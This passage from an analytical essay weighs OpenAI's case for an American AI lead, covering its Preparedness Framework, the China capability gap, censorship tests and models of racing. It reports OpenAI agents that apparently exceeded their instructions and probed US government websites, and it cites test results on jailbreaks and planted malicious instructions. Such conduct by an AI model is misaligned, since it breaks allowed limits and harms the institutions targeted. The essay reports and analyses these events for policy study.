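Some safeguards also take a lot of computing power to run. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it if OpenAI leaves much of its other computing unmonitored. Altman has also promised that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns part of the company, will spend heavily on resilience, and the value of the foundation's stake depends on how well the company does.

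None of this requires the United States to lead. A British or Canadian laboratory with enough customers could pay for the same research, and the United States could lead while OpenAI was far behind Google and Anthropic. In "Our principles", Altman attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power to its belief in universal prosperity, not to safety. Monitoring also adds a percentage to the costs of large and small developers alike, so having more money does not remove the temptation to skip it.

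### If a rival releases an unsafe model

Part of OpenAI's safety policy depends explicitly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may release it only with sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

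Under a clause headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
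- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

If a rival released a model that would help anyone make a known biological weapon, a terrorist would presumably use it. OpenAI's filters would then prevent fewer attacks while still blocking legitimate biologists, so OpenAI could relax the filters a little without making the world much more dangerous.

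This reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. If a rival's model escapes human control, an escape by OpenAI's model would be no less harmful and would leave the world with two dangerous systems. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most reductions in safeguards against misalignment, although the clause does not treat misalignment separately.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of the clause, in which OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" after such a release. OpenAI's announcement listed the conditions in the next sentence. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

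OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the group's judgment.

The clause applies to a careless developer in any country. If Chinese companies are behind, they will probably reach the dangerous thresholds later, so a US lead would delay one possible reason for OpenAI to loosen its rules. The lead would not stop a careless American developer, who would be more likely to reach those thresholds first.

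The April 2025 wording still appears to be current. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it said it would revise the document. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, but still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It apparently did not do so, although it set out stronger safeguards for Astra before releasing the model.

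### How large a lead?

OpenAI has not specified how far ahead the United States needs to be, and the answer depends on what the lead is for. On its 2025 safety page, the company worried about authoritarian regimes "pulling ahead", which democracies could prevent by keeping level. Rough parity might also be enough to deter attacks. Altman's 2024 op-ed described a larger ambition, in which a US-led coalition makes the world more democratic, and that would require more than parity.

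Slowing down for safety without falling behind requires a lead at least as long as the delay, unless the rival slows down too. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. If every such pause shortened the lead by two weeks, thirteen of them would use up a six-month lead. Nobody knows whether six months would be enough time to align superintelligence.

A temporary US lead may be enough to set standards. The US needs leverage while countries negotiate and adopt the rules, but the rules can survive afterwards if everyone finds them useful. ICANN, which Altman once proposed as a model, continued after US oversight ended. Funding safety work requires customers and investors, but perhaps not a lead over China.

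A modest lead would serve most of OpenAI's purposes, and the company seems to expect some advantages to be brief. In its 2026 cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI wrote that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay with a few leading American laboratories "for long", because techniques spread and competitors adapt. The overall lead could still last, since rivals can catch up with last year's American models while American developers stay a year ahead. But each dangerous capability will reach other countries after a delay, so even a lasting lead would not replace resilience.

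Recursive self-improvement could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, even if the developer never sought it. OpenAI's framework treats self-improvement as Critical when, among other signs, AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. If an American developer reached that speed while a Chinese rival was four months behind and still working at the 2024 pace, the lead would grow to twenty months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the rival reached the same point.

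OpenAI's own framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Yet Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he considers it the only way to remain at the frontier. The rule would therefore apply when stopping would most harm OpenAI's competitive position.

### Can one country lead while power disperses?

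The size of the lead also matters for OpenAI's promise to spread power. Altman and Pachocki wanted a future in which many people, companies, communities and countries can "build, benefit, and hold power". A small American lead fits this well enough, since others could still build strong AI of their own, but a decisive and lasting lead would contradict it, at least where countries are concerned.

OpenAI's usual answer is that Americans would build the best models and everyone would have access to them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's alternative to control by a few companies was access for users, and that he did not mention a varied market of competing providers. Access gives people some power, since a small business with a capable AI model can do work that once needed a large staff. But a supplier can raise prices,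 change the model or cut a customer off, and customers have no such power over the supplier. Altman's proposed forum would use this power that suppliers hold.

OpenAI could reply that power can be spread only if the US leads, because an authoritarian state in the lead would presumably keep the strongest AI for itself. This is a serious argument for preventing such a state from gaining a decisive advantage. It does not justify a decisive American advantage, because several democracies with comparable AI would also prevent this, and power would be less concentrated. It also doesn't address Altman's own warning in April about a small handful of companies controlling superintelligence. He returned to this worry in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The companies closest to superintelligence, including OpenAI, are mostly American,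 so a larger US lead could make such control more likely.

Dispersing power also makes safety harder to maintain. The more countries and companies can build frontier models, the more of them have to agree before the world can slow down, and the more likely it is that one will be careless. In the November 2026 essay, Altman and Brockman credited commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, while in July Altman had blamed commercial pressures for unsafe racing. Competition could plausibly have both effects. Altman acknowledged part of this trade-off in "Our principles", writing that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up some user empowerment for more resilience. He did not discuss whether the United States might have to give up some of its lead for the same reason.

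## Is OpenAI's description of China and Chinese AI accurate?

OpenAI's case for a US lead depends on its description of China. Its leaders have warned that Chinese developers are close behind and implied that Beijing is racing towards AGI. They have also argued that Chinese models remain under the Communist Party's control wherever they are used, and that the Chinese state uses AI for repression. The claims that Chinese developers are close behind and that the state uses AI for repression are well supported, while the claim about a race to AGI has the least support.

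### How close is China?

Lehane told the White House in March 2025 that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He was right that it wasn't wide, since most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. But the lead has been roughly that size since 2023.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match American scores. The delay has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later, in July, with 145.3. Epoch's margin of error for the Qwen model runs from 141.9 to 148.4. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that margin covers more than five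 months of progress, and the average over several years is much more reliable than any single comparison.

CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from exam marking when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April. It estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the probability of a model solving a task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro was close to the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

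DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, about as well as GPT-5.5, but such tests are now too easy to separate the best models. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably the better one, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and developers can't tune their models to a test they have never seen.

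The gap was somewhat smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December and matched an Anthropic model from February in cyber skills.

Then on 16 July Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) on Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* gives the scores as 1,679 for Kimi and 1,631 for Fable. Arena's ratings follow a standard Elo scale, on which a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes.

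That is a real achievement in one kind of work, but a week later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed a large gap in another, cyberattacks. The two institutes had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that a preliminary, unofficial Epoch score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi was therefore roughly what one would have expected from China by July, and it did not erase the American lead.

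Some widely quoted figures make the gap look very small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Stanford's 2025 edition based its equivalent figure on Arena ratings. If the newer figures also come from ratings, the percentages mean little, because the zero point on such scales is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage without any change in the models.

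#### Open models and scarce chips

China leads in open-weight models. Counterpoint Research found in July that the only open models scoring above 50 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both Chinese. The closest non-Chinese open model, from Nvidia, scored 38. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called Moonshot's model clearly the strongest open model released so far. The best open models still trail the best closed ones, by an average of four months or eight index points in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the usual pace of progress, eight points would take nearly seven months, so the gap can look larger in points than in months.

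China is much further behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's total output of AI computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. His estimate covers only Huawei's chips, and Chinese developers also use others. Some developers rent American chips in other countries, and the analyst Dylan Patel thought this made part of the export restrictions pointless, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

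Chinese models also depend partly on American ones. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American models' output, a practice known as distillation. Analysts quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* did not think distillation alone explained the narrowing gap, and greater efficiency is another explanation. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own talent, data and chips from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. A measured gap of seven months reflects both, and could widen if China lost access to the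 American sources.

Events in November gave some support to this view. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its target of releasing its next flagship model that month, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. It also reported that Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all access to computing power abroad. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in complaining about the controls. But they are consistent with Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which estimated that the gap could reach nine months.

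OpenAI is right that China is close behind, but there is only weak evidence that the lead is steadily narrowing. The lead in models shrank in the summer of 2026 and may now be growing again. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Congressman Ro Khanna still cited experts who put the lead at three to six months (Khanna, 2026).

### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

The 2030 goal that Altman cited in his op-ed was the last of three stages in the State Council's 2017 plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan (about $150 billion). It covers research, factories, hospitals, courts and defence. It is a plan to compete, but it sets no date for AGI.

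The most quoted sign that China's leaders care about AGI is a line in the official summary of an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body. The line called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which would describe ChatGPT, and the summary doesn't make clear which the Politburo meant.

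Later policy is clearer, and it is mostly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. In August the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for AI agents, smart devices and similar products. It told officials to spread AI in areas including science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government. A government that thought AGI was imminent and decisive would more likely concentrate its scarce chips in one or two laboratories than set adoption targets for consumer devices.

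Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and that talk of a race could help start one. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had taken the opposite view in November 2024. It recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, but its report offered little evidence that Beijing had such a programme.

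Some evidence points the other way. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, describes state-backed institutes that seek general intelligence by routes other than large language models, such as AI that learns by interacting with the physical world. Chinese companies' goals also go beyond official plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government could adopt these aims quickly if it came to believe in them, and outsiders might not learn of a secret project for some time.

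China's investment in AI suggests that it is not in an all-out race. According to Caixin Global, the AI Index counted $285.9 billion in American private AI investment in the latest year. China's national AI investment fund, which the government set up in January 2025, had about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese one covers a single fund and leaves out local governments and the large internet companies. But if Beijing were trying to reach AGI before the United States at almost any cost, the central government would probably be investing far more.

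Beijing appears to want to lead in AI mainly by making its own chips and spreading AI through the economy, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. OpenAI could still reasonably call this a race, but it is not one in which the first country to build AGI wins everything. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology mostly by adopting it widely. China's approach may well be a strong one in a race to do that.

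### What China says it wants

China presents itself as the champion of countries the United States might leave out. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposed drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and called for AI to remain under human control. The criticism of exclusive groups applies to the coalition Altman proposed nine months later.

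In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan on global governance that included shared computing infrastructure, open-source cooperation, common safety standards and help for developing countries. He proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization the same day. A year later, Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi promised cooperation through the new organization across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

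This message has some substance, because a university in Nairobi can download GLM-5.2 for free without asking permission. Free models also serve China's interests by making other countries familiar with Chinese technology, just as OpenAI hopes American data centres will make them familiar with American technology. The emphasis on sovereignty suits the Chinese government, which doesn't want outsiders to judge how it uses AI at home.

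Beijing is also becoming more protective of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

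Because the draft exempts open models, it doesn't contradict Xi's speech outright. But its controls would let Beijing decide who gets companies' unpublished technology. That partly supports OpenAI's warning about relying on Chinese suppliers, though the same warning applies to American ones.

### Do Chinese models carry state control?

Chinese regulations in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A developer can comply by training the model to avoid certain answers, filtering what its website displays, or both.

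The US government's best-known test, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. That ratio doesn't show how often this happened, but a later test gives a better idea. In November 2025, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a set of political questions and measured the share of Party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had a similar average in Chinese.

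Academic work supports the general finding. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's chatbot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3%. OpenAI's claim about censorship is therefore correct, but users who ask in Chinese face much more censorship than the foreign customers OpenAI wants to win over.

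#### The app and the download

The Chinese company DeepSeek has the most control when people use its hosted service. It holds their data and can change its app's filters at any time without telling anyone. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a Chinese cloud company related to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

Capable users who download the weights can retrain the model to remove most of its censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions on some 300 topics that China censors. Most users won't retrain the model, however, so the Party's views may still spread through the default version.

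Hidden faults are harder to find and fix. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have caused the difference. It thought that training the model to treat some topics as bad had probably made it behave worse in general when those topics came up. It did not think that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to sabotage anyone. This falls short of Lehane's warning that the Party could order a company to manipulate its models, but it suggests that political training can make a product less safe in ways that users don't expect.

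#### Weak safeguards are a separate matter

American officials often discuss censorship and poor security together. In NIST's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

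These are serious weaknesses, but they don't show state control, and newer Chinese models vary. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked against GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused to help in ten tests that involved building working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran these tests on downloaded weights and warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. It also noted that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, which is true of American open models too.

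CAISI has political reasons to find fault with Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favor Chinese models, including that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

Its work on censorship seems to have stopped, although Trump's AI Action Plan asked for it. The July assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no censorship test. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to explain the omission, citing Chow (2026), *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. OpenAI's claim about state narratives therefore rests largely on tests of older models when applied to the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

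### Does the Chinese state use AI for repression?

OpenAI has some direct evidence, because people with apparent links to the Chinese state have used ChatGPT despite the company's ban on users in China. Since 2024, OpenAI has published regular reports on accounts it has closed for misuse.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a group had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was supposed to search X, Facebook and other sites for calls to protest about human rights in China and pass the results to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that any authority had received them. The tool seemed to run on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, which would weaken the idea that American AI is democratic by origin.

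That October, OpenAI reported on accounts that appeared to have ties to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help planning a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that China has detained in large numbers in Xinjiang. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later uploaded progress reports on a much larger effort to harass critics of the Party abroad, in which some operators posed as American immigration officials.

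These reports are detailed and quite plausible, but they have limits as evidence. OpenAI sees only its own users, decides which cases to publish, and benefits commercially if readers distrust China. A user's request for a plan also doesn't prove that anyone built the system. But the reports cover other countries too. The first, in May 2024, described operations from Russia, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel as well as China.

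Independent research makes a stronger case, though most of it concerns older kinds of AI. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used to report to a central data system. The system flagged people for behaviour such as using too much electricity or not socialising with neighbours, and officers then investigated them. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and that the purchases appeared to reduce later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then also developed more software for commercial customers. Repression and innovation helped each other in this case, which is evidence against the idea that authoritarian control always holds technology back.

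Many countries besides China use AI for surveillance. Steven Feldstein found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that at least 75 of 176 countries did so, including 51% of advanced democracies. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Many of these uses were lawful, such as ordinary policing, so the count measures how widely the technology had spread, not how many governments abused it.

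The United States also has cases that look more like political control. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who seemed to support Hamas. But university staff could sue over the wider policy of deporting foreigners for pro-Palestinian speech, and that September a federal judge in Boston ruled that the policy violated the First Amendment. Uyghurs flagged by the Xinjiang system had no court that would hear such a case.

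## Would a US lead make advanced AI safer?

OpenAI could be wrong that an American lead makes the most powerful AI systems safer, even if it is right that Chinese developers are close behind and that the Chinese state uses AI for repression. A lead gives the US extra time, but whether that makes anyone safer depends on how the US uses it and how its rivals respond.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) makes the fullest case that a US lead would make advanced AI safer. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then make a decade of progress in a year or less. Developers would be relying on systems they barely understood, and would repeatedly have to decide whether it was safe to continue. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could stop for some months to fix what was wrong, while one with a two-month lead would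 almost certainly continue for fear that its rival would get through the same stage first.

Aschenbrenner also thought a clear lead would let the United States offer China a deal in which it would share in the peaceful benefits and accept limits on dangerous uses. He expected the government to take charge of the final stage of developing superintelligence, and preferred that to leaving it with a private company, because American checks and balances had held up through earlier transformative technologies.

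Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended a similar idea in a January 2026 essay. He wanted export controls to slow authoritarian countries by a few years, giving democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. Companies within the democracies would still race one another, which he proposed to address with common laws and industry standards. Aschenbrenner had relied on a government project to solve the same problem.

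OpenAI's own history offers some evidence that companies are more cautious when they have a lead. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing it and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had as good a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. Testing time fell as OpenAI's lead shrank, as one would expect if Aschenbrenner is right, but most of the competitors that had caught up by then were American.

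The other argument for a US lead is that the first very powerful systems would appear in a country with courts, elections and a free press. Events in September 2026 gave this some support. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the evaluator Transluce also said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The agencies answered reporters' questions, and lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. The public would probably have learned much less about a similar incident at a laboratory in Hangzhou.

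Even so, accountability had its limits, because courts and newspapers can only act on what they find out, and in AI much of that comes from staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) is a condensed Chinese version of an October interview in which the interviewer asked Altman about reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for giving confidential information to an outside organisation. Altman declined to discuss individuals. He said OpenAI supported outside testing, but that people had to respect confidentiality agreements.

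### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the link between leads and safety mathematically in "Racing to the precipice" (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

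The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins with a safe AI;
- 1 − *e* for a team that loses to a safe AI;
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The number *e*, also between 0 and 1, measures the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows how capable everyone else is, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the second team can expect a payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The second team could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. The gamble is worthwhile when

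*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be as careful as Δ/*e*, but if it takes any more care the second team will undercut it and win. At the safest equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, the leader chooses exactly that level. The chance of disaster is then

1 − Δ/*e*,

or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With no lead at all, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

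Suppose making the AI completely safe would take ten months of work. A one-month lead is then Δ = 0.1, and a seven-month lead, about the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, is Δ = 0.7.

| Enmity (*e*) | Chance of disaster with a one-month lead | Chance of disaster with a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0% |

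The ten-month figure is invented, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the pattern supports Aschenbrenner's argument, since the larger lead is safer at every level of enmity. Reducing enmity also helps. With a one-month lead, the danger falls by nearly half if the rival comes to see defeat as a disappointment rather than a catastrophe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave every team the same enmity. If enmity differs between teams, the formula uses the second team's, because that team decides whether to gamble. With American developers ahead, the risk in the model depends on how much Chinese developers fear an American victory, not on how much Americans fear China. If OpenAI's contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI persuades Beijing that the United States would use a lead to dominate China, *e* rises, and so does the chance of disaster at any given lead. Altman said in the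 October interview that he wants America to lead but not to be the only country that benefits, which would lower both if Beijing believed him.

The model also found, surprisingly, that the danger rose on average as teams learned more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores in November gave rivals that sort of knowledge. But the model doesn't include agreements between developers, who can't agree on limits without some shared measure.

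#### What the model leaves out

In the model, a large lead guarantees safety because the leader gains nothing by finishing further ahead, so it uses the lead to be careful. A real developer can use the same months to win customers, raise money or extend its lead, so a large lead gives it time to be careful but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

The model's other omissions affect its result in different directions. Some safety work makes a product better, so caution is less of a disadvantage than the model assumes. In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but a careless developer in fifth place can also lose control of a system. The race in the model has one finishing line, although OpenAI expects a long series of steadily more capable systems. Nobody in the model can steal the leader's work or bomb its data centres.

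### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. In their view, people who believe they are in a race have less patience for careful debate about safety and are more willing to cut corners, and rivals who hear such talk may start racing in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the argument again in 2025.

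In a well-known Cold War precedent, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1961 American satellites showed that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

Defenders of a US lead can reply that AI companies compete for money, staff and prestige whether or not politicians call it a race. Altman wanted to get ahead of Google in 2015, long before he talked about China. Several Chinese companies also aim to build AGI. A government that stopped using the word "race" would still face those rivals, and might protect model weights less carefully.

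The reply is right about where competition comes from, but it doesn't justify the rhetoric. The US government can protect model weights, test models and restrict chip exports without saying that only one side can win. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection therefore applies much more to the way OpenAI has argued for a US lead than to the lead itself.

### Would a rival let the leader win?

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang considered what a nuclear power would do if it saw a rival about to build superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to disarm everyone else. They argued that either outcome threatens the state that is behind, so it has a strong reason to stop the project.

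The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" described a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If those failed, it could attack power plants or the data centres themselves. The paper argued that the threat might deter all sides from seeking dominance, so it advised against an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

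Sabotage may be less effective than its proponents hoped. Better algorithms leave little for a satellite to photograph, and a developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of the weights. An attacker could not be sure it had succeeded and would risk war with a nuclear power. These doubts mainly weaken sabotage as a deterrent. A frightened government might still attack and fail, which would be worse for everyone than successful deterrence. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that states will treat such buildings as targets, though Iran was already at war and was not trying to prevent superintelligence.

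In the race model, a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one, but this objection implies that a larger lead is more frightening and so more likely to start a conflict. A seven-month lead in commercial models has not provoked one, though a lead that was about to become permanent might. The best lead would be large enough to allow a pause and small enough that the leaders of the country behind did not feel doomed, but nobody knows whether any lead would meet both conditions.

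In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman say they think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma often used to describe arms races, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Because a race risks both war and loss of control, each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The useful step is then to check what the other side is doing, and getting further ahead can make it harder to win that side's confidence.

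A supporter of a US lead would answer that this confidence is missing. Governments can count large data centres, but they would struggle to rule out a secret project that used rented chips and new methods. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a lead while negotiating, but a poor one for refusing to negotiate until the lead is larger.

### Can the leader keep what it has?

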